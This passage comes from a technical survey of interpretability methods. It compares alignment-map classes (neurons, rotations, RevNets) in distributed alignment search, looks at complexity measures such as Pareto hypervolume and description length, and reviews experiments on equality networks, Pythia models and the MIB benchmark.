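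| Map class | Parameters | Parameters that affect the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | none (16 choices) | none (16 choices) |
| Rotations | 120 | 15 |
| Rotation, then a 2×2 matrix | 124 | 30 |
| All invertible linear maps | 256 | 30 |
| One-block RevNet, width 16 | 560 | no simple formula |

The RevNet figure assumes that $F$ and $G$ each have a single hidden layer with biases. By the measure in the first column, the 2×2 matrix barely enlarges the class of rotations, while removing all restrictions on the linear map roughly doubles it. By the measure in the second column, the whole increase comes with the 2×2 matrix.

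Effective complexity also depends on the network. The RevNet that failed on the algorithm copying $x_1$ had as many parameters as the one that scored almost perfectly on the two equality relations. Two papers from 2020 proposed better complexity measures for probes, and both can be adapted to interventions.

### Pareto probing

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pareto Probing* that judging probes by accuracy alone or by simplicity alone gives absurd results. Under a weak assumption, a language model's representation of a sentence contains as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, so a powerful enough probe will mostly measure what is in the sentence. Among very simple probes, the best representation for labelling parts of speech was a one-hot code, a vector that records only which word is present. It beat BERT, a pretrained language model, because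 a word's identity usually determines its part of speech.

Their solution was to treat accuracy and complexity as two objectives. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto frontier is the set of such probes. To summarise a frontier they used its hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area under it. If the points on the frontier have complexities $c_1 < \dots < c_m$ and accuracies $a_1 < \dots < a_m$, the area is

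$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,(c_{j+1} - c_j), \qquad c_{m+1} = c_{\max}$$

Without the upper limit $c_{\max}$, the area would be infinite when complexity has no bound. The choice of limit can change which network scores higher. Suppose alignment maps for one network reach an IIA of 0.6 at complexity 2, 0.8 at 5 and 0.95 at 9, while maps for a second network reach 0.9 at complexity 2 and never improve. With a limit of 10, the areas are 5.95 and 7.2, so the second network scores higher. With a limit of 100, they are 91.45 and 88.2, so the first does. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve.

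A trade-off curve for interventions becomes a frontier of this kind once each map is assigned a complexity score. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of the probe's matrix and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Neither measure works directly on alignment maps, because every invertible matrix has full rank and every rotation of a $d$-dimensional space has nuclear norm $d$.

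Rank and nuclear norm become useful when applied to the matrix that performs the swap. For a linear map $A$, this matrix is $A^{-1}PA$, where $P$ keeps the assigned coordinates and sets the others to zero. Its rank is the intervention size. When one coordinate is swapped, its nuclear norm is $|r|\,|w|$, which measures how strongly the map can amplify a difference. This norm equals 1 for every rotation and grows as the directions of $r$ and $w$ move apart. It is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, for the map in the two-bit example.

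A RevNet's swap isn't a single matrix, so it needs a different measure of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues also measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise. They shuffled the labels, trained the probe on them, and recorded its accuracy on those same training examples. In a second version they shuffled the inputs too, which showed how far the probe relied on structure in real sentences. For interventions, an experimenter could keep the base and source pairs, shuffle the algorithm's answers among them, run DAS, and record the IIA on the training pairs.

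Every class would need the same number of pairs, because a RevNet that can memorise a small set may fail on a larger one. The result would also depend on the frozen network as well as the map, since every answer has to pass through the network's later layers. This is arguably an advantage over a parameter count, which doesn't reflect the layer's geometry.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender has both the representations and their labels, a receiver has only the representations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the representations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a model can learn to predict the labels early on, and the remaining labels then take few bits to send.

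In the online version of the code, both sides agree in advance on the probe, its starting point and its training procedure.

1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels at full price, $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Both sides train the probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the trained probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
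4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left.

The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\; \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is a representation, $y_n$ is its label, $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, and $t_S$ is the size of the dataset. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

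For interventions, $x_n$ is a pair of base and source, $y_n$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap, and the trained map and the frozen network together give the probability. DAS already minimises the same logarithmic loss, so the calculation only requires running it on growing subsets. Here is an invented example with 800 swaps and two possible answers.

| Answers | Rotation: bits each | Rotation: total | RevNet: bits each | RevNet: total |
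|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.3 | 120 |
| All | | 230 | | 500 |

Sending the answers without a model would take 800 bits. Both maps might reach the same IIA after training on all 800 swaps, but the rotation needed far fewer examples to reach it.

For probes, the method distinguished cases that accuracy could not reliably separate. Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to predict either real parts of speech or random tags assigned to each word. At the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their code was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was longer in all ten. Replacing the trained ELMo with a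 randomly initialised one lowered part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer above the word embeddings only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the description length, and found that it agreed with the online code. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which uses description-length probes to evaluate explanations, cites earlier work in which variational codes were often loose and online codes tighter. For alignment maps, the online code is also easier to use because the variational code would require a probabilistic version of every map.

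Neither code removes all arbitrary choices. Pimentel and colleagues objected that description length depends on a prior over models, which a researcher could adjust to favour a particular probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length still depends on the starting point, the training procedure and the block sizes. With interventions, the map also can't change how confident the frozen network is, and each confident mistake makes the code much longer. For example, a correct answer that receives a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. A map with a fairly high IIA could therefore produce a longer code than using no model at all.

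Sutter and colleagues list both approaches among probing research's answers to the problem of complexity, without treating either as settled. Their own experiments vary only the type, depth and width of the map. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use description length in a general theory of explanation. They propose fixing a standard of faithfulness and minimising the complexity of the explanation that meets it. For alignment maps, this would mean setting a required IIA and looking for the simplest map that reaches it. No published study seems to have calculated a hypervolume or an online code length for interchange interventions.

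### Training every class with equal care

A trade-off curve compares the results of separate searches, so a class of maps that is tuned better than the others will look richer than it is. Using identical settings for every class can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits rotations may be poor for an eight-block RevNet. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each class, with the same limit on training steps, and to choose among them on validation data.

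Training details mattered in Sutter and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, a family of language models released for research. For the two smallest models, the maps converged only after the researchers switched to 64-bit arithmetic and raised the learning rate tenfold. They also tested five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, trained with different random seeds. In one version they found no good alignment even with a RevNet, although the model had learned the task. They suspect that the map was poorly trained, since they couldn't tune it extensively. A reader who saw only that model's curve might have attributed the low score to the network itself.

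Training the map from several random seeds reveals some of these failures. The maximum across seeds is closer to the best attainable IIA, which is what nesting constrains, while the mean shows what a typical run achieves. Suppose 30% of runs for some class reach an IIA of 1 and the rest stay at 0.5. The expected mean is 0.65 for any number of runs, but the chance that the maximum is 1 rises from about 66% with three seeds to about 97% with ten. A class can therefore score higher on the maximum simply by having more runs. Sutter and colleagues report both the mean and the maximum for their main equality results, over ten seeds. Their later plots use five seeds and show the mean in some cases and the maximum in others, which makes heights hard to compare between plots.

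Stopping training too soon can also make a map look worse than it is. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for an untrained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. They describe this as severe grokking, which means a long period of poor performance followed by rapid improvement. With their batch size, the run lasted about 7,800 steps, so if they had stopped three quarters of the way through, they would have recorded a failure for a map that later succeeded.

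Early stopping can cause the same error automatically. In the equality experiments, training ended after five epochs (about 1,000 steps) without sufficient improvement. That rule would have cut off a run with a plateau like Pythia's. If richer maps have longer plateaus, a short limit will flatten the right-hand side of the trade-off curve, so the loss curves are worth publishing alongside the scores. The online code has the same problem, since the next block takes more bits to send if the map is still on its plateau when the current block ends.

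When the classes are nested, an experimenter can also start each richer map from the best simpler one. For example, a RevNet with a rotation in front can start with the trained rotation and with $F$ and $G$ set to zero. If the experimenter keeps the version with the best validation score, the validation curve can't fall as the maps get richer. This may keep the search near the linear solution, so the experimenter should also use random starts.

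## What do the measured curves look like?

Sutter and colleagues have made the fullest measurements so far, fitting three kinds of map (selected neurons, rotations and RevNets of several sizes) to networks on three tasks. They did not try linear maps other than rotations, so their curves do not cover them. Even the experiments on the smallest networks took three weeks on ten computers.

### The hierarchical equality task

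The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and after training it answers more than 99% of inputs correctly. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms. The two described earlier are "left equality", whose inner node stores whether $x_1 = x_2$, and "first argument", whose inner node copies $x_1$. The third, "both equalities", stores each of the two equalities in its own node and then compares them.

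Each equality held in half of the inputs, which puts the no-change score at 0.5 for all three algorithms.

Selected neurons generally gave the lowest scores. Under rotations, IIA for both equalities and for left equality fell substantially in the third layer, similar to what Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found in 2023. A RevNet with ten blocks of width 16 kept both scores close to 1 in every layer. The RevNet failed on first argument, for which IIA also stayed around 0.5 under the other two kinds of map.

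The drop in the third layer follows from the network's design. As Sutter and colleagues define it, the network computes its answer from that layer with a weighted sum, and answers True if $w \cdot h$ is positive. Under any linear map, the hidden state after a swap is one part that depends only on the base plus another that depends only on the source, so

$$w \cdot h' = a(b) + c(s)$$

For left equality, this sum should be positive when the source's left pair and the base's right pair either both match or both fail to match. Take a base $b_1$ whose right pair matches and a base $b_2$ whose right pair does not. Take a source $s_1$ whose left pair matches and a source $s_2$ whose left pair does not. Four conditions must then hold:

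$$a(b_1) + c(s_1) > 0, \qquad a(b_2) + c(s_2) > 0, \qquad a(b_1) + c(s_2) < 0, \qquad a(b_2) + c(s_1) < 0$$

Adding the first two gives the same total as adding the last two, so the total would have to be both positive and negative. This is impossible, so at least one of the four swaps must fail. Since the four combinations are equally common, no linear map can exceed an IIA of 0.75 in the third layer. The same limit applies to both equalities.

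A RevNet can score above 0.75 because its inverse can combine the base's part and the source's part non-linearly. Nothing after the third layer can compare the two equalities, so when a RevNet scores close to 1 at that layer, the map itself must be computing the comparison.

So a researcher using only rotations would conclude that the equalities are easier to find early in the network, while one using only the ten-block RevNet would see no difference between layers.

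Smaller RevNets provide some of the intermediate points on the curve. Sutter and colleagues found that the gains from greater width and intervention size, already described for one-block RevNets, also appear in the other layers and for left equality. Some of these one-block maps scored well below the ten-block map, so accuracy rises gradually between rotations and the largest map, but where it rises depends on how many coordinates each variable gets.

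### Equality networks before and during training

Sutter and colleagues also tracked equality networks through two epochs (passes over the training data). They froze the networks at intervals and fitted rotations and increasingly complex RevNets to them, with eight coordinates per variable. They plotted the best score from five random seeds.

Before any training, the most complex RevNet scored above 0.8 for both equalities in the first layer, which is more than 60% of the way from the no-change score of 0.5 to a perfect score. The paper defines the first hidden layer as just the input multiplied by a matrix of weights, which are random before training. The layer therefore holds all four objects in scrambled form but does not compare any of them.

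Theorem 1 doesn't directly cover this result, because its proof needs at least one unassigned coordinate in each layer, and here two variables with eight coordinates each take up all 16 neurons. The flexible map worked even without an unassigned coordinate. Sutter and colleagues note that some earlier studies had already found above-chance scores on random networks, so the problem predates the use of RevNets, though large RevNets make it much worse.

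At the start of training, only the richest maps scored well, but simpler maps gradually caught up by the end. The left-hand side of the curve therefore rose, while the right-hand side was already high and could rise less. In untrained networks, good maps were easier to find in the later layers than in the first. For rotations in the trained network, this pattern is roughly reversed.

The First argument algorithm behaved differently, and its curve was higher partway through training than at the end. Some alignment appeared during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, and then faded. A plausible reason is that training gradually shrank the differences that identify $x_1$.

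### Indirect object identification in language models

The second task uses ordinary sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the language model has to name the recipient. For example, the right continuation of "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" is "Anna".

The algorithm has one inner node, which stores the order of the names. If the giver is the person named first, the full sentence follows the pattern ABAB (Anna, Ben, Anna, Ben), and the algorithm returns the second name. If the giver is the person named second, the pattern is ABBA, and the algorithm returns the first name.

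Suppose the base is the sentence in which Ben gives Anna the coin, and the source is "Carl and Dora baked a cake. Carl gave it to". The base has the pattern ABBA and the source ABAB. Replacing the base's pattern with the source's should make the model answer "Ben". This differs from both the base's original answer (Anna) and the source's (Dora), so the map has to transfer the pattern without the names. The only possible answers are the first tokens of the base's two names, so guessing between them would score about 0.5.

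Sutter and colleagues ran this test on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They intervened at the middle layer and trained each map on two passes over a million interventions.

Of the four models, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the RevNet aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four before training. For the 31-million and 70-million models, the alignment score was lower after full training than before it. A researcher who compared only those two scores would conclude that training had made the models less like the algorithm, even though they could not do the task before or after training.

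The drop may occur because the hidden states of small language models come to point in a narrow range of directions late in training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for the RevNet to reach the information it needs. They did not test this explanation, but the drop resembles what happened with the first argument in the equality network. In both cases, the rich map did worse after training, probably because the information had become less accessible.

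For the 410-million-parameter model, the analysis was repeated at successive training checkpoints with RevNets of one, two, four and eight blocks. These results are the closest the literature has to a full trade-off curve tracked over training.

| Map class | Untrained model | During training | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | No near-perfect alignment | Roughly follows the model's accuracy on the task | Close to 1 |
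| RevNet, 1 or 2 blocks | Not yet perfect | Rises to a perfect score | 1 |
| RevNet, 4 blocks | Close to 1 | Mostly close to 1, with a dip at step 1000 | Close to 1 |
| RevNet, 8 blocks | Close to 1 | Close to 1 throughout | Close to 1 |

Each column of the table is a trade-off curve. The curve for the untrained model climbs steeply and levels off at about four blocks. The curve for the fully trained model is almost flat, because rotations already score close to 1. The model only begins to get the task right at around step 3000, so the eight-block RevNet achieves near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy long before the model can do the task.

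The dip at step 1000 may reflect an early stage of training, when language models learn how common each token is. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the 410-million-parameter model's output depended little on the context at this point. If so, changing the hidden state would have had little effect on the answer. The eight-block map could still steer the model, but the four-block map did so less well.

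IIA with rotations follows the model's ability much more closely than IIA with RevNets, but not perfectly. At some checkpoints it was higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can supply part of the solution. RevNets do this to a greater extent on untrained models.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the comparison of untrained and fully trained models on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each with a different random seed. Three versions gave perfect alignment under the RevNet. The third seed, discussed in the previous section, produced a model that learned the task but on which the RevNet failed, and the fourth produced a model that never learned the task. Because one of the five seeds gave an unexplained failure, a curve from a single model is risky to interpret. The perfect scores on untrained models also depend on the test sentences reusing names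 from the map's training data.

### Networks with a known algorithm

In the experiments so far, nobody knows for certain which algorithm the trained network uses. A third task gets around this. The input is six objects in three pairs. Let $L$, $M$ and $R$ record whether the left, middle and right pairs match. By the distributive law of logic, the correct answer can take two forms:

$$(L \wedge M) \vee (M \wedge R) \;=\; M \wedge (L \vee R)$$

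Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Each side of the equation is an algorithm with two inner nodes. And-Or-And stores $L \wedge M$ and $M \wedge R$, and returns True if either is true. And-Or stores $M$ and $L \vee R$, and returns True if both are true.

And-Or-And and And-Or always agree on ordinary inputs but can disagree under interventions. Suppose the middle pair of the base input does not match, so $M$ is False. Replacing $L \wedge M$ with True in And-Or-And makes the answer True, but replacing $L \vee R$ with True in And-Or leaves it False, because $M$ is False.

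Sutter and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 24 neurons and chose the interventions so that the algorithm's answer changed in half the cases. The no-change score is therefore 0.5 for any network that solves the task.

The networks were first trained on the task alone, without favouring either algorithm. Under rotations, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And, particularly in the later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 0.5. RevNets with ten blocks scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in every layer. On untrained networks, non-linear maps often scored above 0.8, as they had on the equality task.

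One-block RevNets gave a different ranking from rotations. And-Or-And came close to a perfect score even at a width of 4, while And-Or did not reach a perfect score in the second layer at any width. The two curves therefore appear to cross, with And-Or ahead under rotations, And-Or-And ahead under small RevNets, and the two level under large ones. The scores come from separate experiments with different numbers of runs, so the crossing is not firmly established. If the crossing is real, the choice between two candidate algorithms can depend on the map class.

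During training, And-Or-And's scores under simpler maps rose in the last two layers and then fell, while its scores under RevNets stayed near 1. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may have stored And-Or-And's variables in a simple form at first and in a non-linear form later. Experiments on these networks can't settle this because the networks' true algorithm is unknown.

For the more decisive experiment, Sutter and colleagues built a known algorithm into the networks. They reversed DAS, fixing the map to the identity and using gradient descent to change the networks' weights instead. They assigned each of the algorithm's two variables 12 of the 24 neurons in the second layer. The training examples were split equally between no intervention, replacing the first variable, replacing the second, and replacing both. The trained networks solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy.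 The researchers then froze the weights and tested both algorithms as usual.

| Built-in algorithm | Algorithm tested | Selected neurons and rotations | RevNet, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | About 1 | About 1 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | About 0.75 | Almost the same as for And-Or-And |
| And-Or | And-Or | About 1 | 1 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | About 0.65 | 1 |

These scores are for the second layer, where training placed the algorithm. With rotations, the right algorithm scored higher in both networks, by about 0.25 and 0.35. With the RevNet, the difference almost disappeared. This is the best evidence so far that simple maps can distinguish two algorithms where rich ones cannot, but the setting favours simple maps because training forced each variable into its own block of neurons, where even the identity map was bound to find it. A network that stored the same variables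 non-linearly might give the opposite result under rotations.

The wrong algorithm still scored well above 0.5 under simple maps, which is unsurprising because the two algorithms' nodes overlap. For example, whenever $L \wedge M$ is true, so are $M$ and $L \vee R$. But And-Or-And's nodes don't always determine And-Or's. If $L \wedge M$ and $M \wedge R$ are both False, either the middle pair didn't match, or it matched and the other two didn't. Replacing $M$ with True should give True in some of the first cases but False in all of the second.

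A map can get these cases right only if the layer still contains information that And-Or-And does not use. The RevNet's high scores imply that the layer does. The training made the network use the chosen variables, but it did not remove everything else from the hidden state, and a flexible map can use what remains.

### Other comparisons of map classes

Two papers cover part of the gap between rotations and non-linear maps. *Parasite Features* compares rotations with its slightly larger linear class at each layer of two language models, and finds stronger effects with the larger class. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* extends DAS on recurrent networks from rotations to maps of the form

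$$z = X(h + b)$$

where $X$ is an invertible symmetric matrix and $b$ is a vector of constants. The constants cancel when the map is inverted, so they have no effect on a swap. Most rotations are not symmetric matrices, which might suggest that this class leaves them out. But for every rotation there is a symmetric matrix, a kind of reflection, that produces the same swap. The best attainable IIA therefore can't be lower than for rotations, and the two classes can sit next to each other on a trade-off curve.

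*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes larger language models. The benchmark uses IIA to score methods for locating a variable, and tests them on the same models and data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that added non-linear methods to the benchmark.

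One of the benchmark's tasks tests what a model stores about cities. Given "Paris is on the continent of", the model should answer "Europe". If the experimenter replaces the continent with that of Tokyo, the answer should become "Asia", while the country and language of Paris should stay the same. A second task asks multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the variable in the table below is the position of the correct answer. The scores are percentages for Llama-3.1 8B. The first number is the mean over layers and test sets, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

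| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole hidden state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 46 (68) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 66 (73) |
| Rotations (DAS) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with a tanh function | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | not tested |
| DAS with a small neural network and tanh | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | 81 (94) |

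The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Adding it to DAS raised mean accuracy over all layers by 9 to 12 points on the city variables, a larger gain than the step from neurons to rotations. Adding a small neural network made almost no further difference. On the carry in two-digit addition, tanh did not help. These curves level off well below 100, unlike those for ten-block RevNets on small networks, but the mean may be lower because it includes layers where the variable may be absent.

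The last two rows are also doubtful examples of richer map classes. Arad and colleagues explain that the small neural network is used only during training. If the final map is an ordinary rotation, its higher score means that the original DAS runs had not found the best rotation, and the gain came from the training procedure. Both methods came from a single team, and Arad and colleagues themselves ask for more controls to check that such methods find variables in the model rather than learn the variables themselves. The four-point gain on the multiple-choice task is based on about 100 training examples and test sets of 50 questions, so each question is worth two points.

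The benchmark also includes two fixed changes of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the hidden state to the directions in which it varies most, and a sparse autoencoder represents it with a large set of learned features, few of which are active at once. The method then selects among these coordinates as it would among neurons. *MIB* found that neither change generally improved on using plain neurons. For the continent variable in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, neurons scored 66, PCA 63 and sparse autoencoder features 64, while DAS scored 75.

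PCA is also a rotation, so the advantage of DAS can't come only from rotating the axes. DAS is the only one of the benchmark's original methods that learns its coordinates using the algorithm's answers, so *MIB* calls its lead unsurprising. Part of the gain from neurons to rotations on these curves comes from that extra supervision.

A curve's direction can also depend on whether it shows the mean across layers or the best layer. For the answer token in the multiple-choice task, on the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5, mean accuracy rises from 35 for swapping the whole hidden state to 46 for neurons, 86 for rotations and 90 with tanh. In the best layer, the same four methods score 99, 94, 95 and 98. When the variable is the answer itself, copying the whole hidden state at a late enough layer copies the answer, so no map is needed.

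## What does the shape of a curve say about the network?

The measured curves differ in how far to the right they rise, and in whether an untrained network's curve rises with them. Both matter, because a score is evidence for an algorithm only if networks that implement it reach that score more often than networks that don't:

$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the network implements the algorithm})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

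Suppose rotations reach an IIA of 0.95 on eight in ten networks that implement an algorithm and on one in ten that don't. A score of 0.95 then multiplies the odds in favour of the algorithm by eight. If a large RevNet reaches 0.95 on every network that implements the algorithm and on nine in ten that don't, the same score multiplies the odds by about 1.1. A reference curve roughly estimates how often networks that don't implement the algorithm reach a given score.

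### Four illustrative curves

The numbers below are invented. Each illustration compares a trained network with an untrained one of the same design and holds the algorithm, layer and intervention size fixed. The no-change score is 0.5. Every RevNet has a trainable rotation in front, so each class contains the one to its left.

| Illustration | Network | Selected neurons | Rotations | RevNet, 1 block | RevNet, 4 blocks | RevNet, 8 blocks |
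|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | Trained | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Untrained | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Shared late rise | Trained | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| | Untrained | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Lone late rise | Trained | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Untrained | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Flat | Trained | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
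| | Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The obvious explanation of the early rise is that the trained network keeps the variable in a linear subspace and its later layers use it. The map alone probably can't account for the 0.97, since rotations reach only 0.55 on the untrained network. But the network might compute a different variable that usually agrees with the algorithm's, which a researcher could check by testing a rival algorithm on swaps where the two variables disagree. If the variable almost determines the answer, a swap at a late layer might also carry over the source's finished answer. A researcher could detect this using pairs where the source's answer differs from the one the algorithm predicts. Finally, a rotation can combine two directions that the network never connects. One check in *Parasite Features* is to remove the coordinates in question and see whether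 the model can still do the task.

The shared late rise is little evidence for or against the network using the algorithm, because two explanations would produce the same curve. The network may not use the algorithm, in which case the large RevNet supplies it, as it does on the untrained network. Or the network may use the algorithm but store its variable in a form that only a large RevNet can isolate. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs a test that the map fails on the untrained network, such as one with names that the map never saw in training. A small map designed for one encoding would also help, because it has less capacity to compute the variable itself.

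A single late rise in the curve would appear if the network encodes the variable non-linearly. It would also appear if the network holds only the ingredients of the variable and the map combines them, as happens in the third layer of the trained equality network. A detour algorithm, like the one in the two-bit example, could distinguish these cases. It computes the answer from a combination of the same ingredients that the network doesn't need to compute. If a one-block RevNet fits the detour equally well, the map is probably combining the ingredients.

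A poor search can produce the same pattern. The search may have stopped before finding the best rotation, or training may have ended while the map for the untrained network was still on a plateau. More seeds and longer runs would show whether either happened.

A flat curve has several possible causes. The layer may have lost the information, or may hold it in differences too small for the map to use. Later layers may ignore this part of the hidden state. The search may also have a bug, and the flat reference curve makes this more likely, because untrained networks usually keep different inputs apart. If the reference had risen to 0.9, the search would evidently work, and the cause would more likely be what training did to the network. A quick check is to fit the map to a small set of pairs. When Sutter and colleagues did this for the first-argument algorithm, the high training score showed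 that the map could steer the network and suggested that the cause was limited capacity. A stronger check is to build the algorithm into a network of the same design and run the same search on it.

### Three ways to summarise a curve

A paper may report a summary instead of the whole curve. One is the simplest class that reaches a set IIA, $t$:

$$c^*(t) = \min\{c : \mathrm{IIA}_c \ge t\}$$

Another is the gap to the reference curve at each step, $g_c = \mathrm{IIA}_c^{\text{trained}} - \mathrm{IIA}_c^{\text{reference}}$. The area under the curve, if the classes are evenly spaced and each counts equally, is simply the mean score. For the invented curves, these come to:

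| Summary | Early rise | Shared late rise | Lone late rise | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest class reaching 0.9, trained | Rotations | RevNet, 8 blocks | RevNet, 1 block | None |
| Simplest class reaching 0.9, untrained | RevNet, 8 blocks | RevNet, 8 blocks | None | None |
| Largest gap | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Area, trained | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The simplest class that reaches the threshold $t$ depends on the choice of $t$. Raising $t$ from 0.9 to 0.95 changes the simplest class for the lone late rise from one block to four, although scores of 0.93 and 0.97 might differ only because of the random seed. Reporting only the simplest class also hides differences below the threshold, so a network that scores 0.89 under rotations looks the same as one that scores 0.5. Without the untrained row, the shared late rise would look like evidence of a complicated encoding.

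The gap doesn't show how high either curve is. A gap of 0.3 could separate 0.55 from 0.85, or 0.7 from 1. It also shrinks when the reference gets close to 1. For the early rise, it falls from 0.42 under rotations to 0.02 under the largest RevNet, though the trained network's score hardly changes. The gap can also be negative, as it was for the two smallest Pythia models. Because it depends on two searches, a failed search on the reference network can widen the gap and be mistaken for a finding about the trained network.

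The area under a curve doesn't show where accuracy rises. A curve that stayed at 0.71 throughout would have the same area as the shared late rise. Adding three larger RevNets that each score 0.98 would increase the area of the shared late rise from 0.71 to 0.81, above that of the lone late rise, without adding any information about the network.

None of these summaries rules out a contrived map. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own metric, which scores how well a simplified causal model matches a detailed one under a given map. Someone can still pass by making the map complex enough. Intervening on several variables at once helps because it tests interactions that single swaps miss, but the paper does not establish which valid simplifications are also good explanations.

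### Why comparisons say more than height

An untrained network is a crude reference because it differs from the trained one in many ways. Testing two algorithms on the same layer, with the same map class, intervention size and training budget, leaves fewer explanations for a difference in IIA between them.

Researchers can check this using networks with a built-in algorithm. Suppose a researcher tests only And-Or on the network built to use And-Or-And. The score is about 0.75 with selected neurons and with rotations, and almost 1 with the ten-block RevNet. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores And-Or's variables non-linearly. Comparing it with an untrained network could raise doubts, since non-linear maps often score well there too, but wouldn't show which algorithm the trained network uses. Testing And-Or-And would, because its score is about 1 even with selected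 neurons.

Requiring a score near 1 under rotations would also have identified the right algorithm in both networks. But that rule works only if the variables sit in clean linear subspaces, as training ensured here. Comparing the two algorithms' scores requires only that the right one be easier to align. This comparison still fails with the ten-block RevNet, which aligns both algorithms almost equally well.

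Comparing layers also gave a result that can be checked independently. Interchange intervention accuracy under rotations drops in the equality network's third layer, which agrees with the limit the network's design sets for linear maps.

One candidate will always rank first, though, even if none of them describes the network. And-Or beat And-Or-And under rotations on the networks trained only on the task, yet Sutter and colleagues suspect that And-Or may not describe those networks either. Some variables are also harder to transfer than others. The first argument consists of four real numbers, while left equality is a single yes-or-no value, so part of the difference between their curves may come from the variables rather than the network.

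A harder test would train a network's weights with the alignment map fixed to a random RevNet instead of the identity. The network would then have a known non-linear encoding of the algorithm, and its curve would show what a late rise looks like when the encoding really is non-linear.

### Why do simpler maps suffice as training proceeds?

As the equality network and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model were trained, simpler maps gradually caught up with the large RevNets in accuracy. One possible explanation is that, as a network learns to use the variable, it represents the variable in a form that later layers can extract, so simple maps can extract it too.

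Sutter and colleagues find the linear reading intuitive for Pythia, because IIA under rotations follows the model's accuracy, but they admit that they can't formalise this preference. Part of the problem is that the experiment is supposed to reveal how the network encodes the variable, but trusting rotations over RevNets already assumes an answer. Geiger and colleagues, writing on computational explanation, suggest using generalisation and prediction to decide which maps to allow.

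Another possibility is that training makes the output easier to steer. If a small change to a trained model's activations is enough to switch its output from one name to the other, simple maps might improve for any variable. Tracking a second variable over the same checkpoints would help distinguish this from the first reading. On the equality network, simple maps got better at both equalities, while the first argument became easier to align partway through training and then harder again. A general gain in steerability wouldn't explain that difference, so the first reading fits better there. The Pythia experiments tracked only one algorithm.

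The theory of how linear structure forms suggests that the change need not be steady or complete. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measured whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts. For example, the difference between a red square and a red circle should be parallel to the difference between a blue square and a blue circle. Their score $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity of these two differences, which is 1 if they are parallel. For a two-layer linear network, under simplifying assumptions, they solved the whole course of training and found that $\alpha$ ends at

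$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

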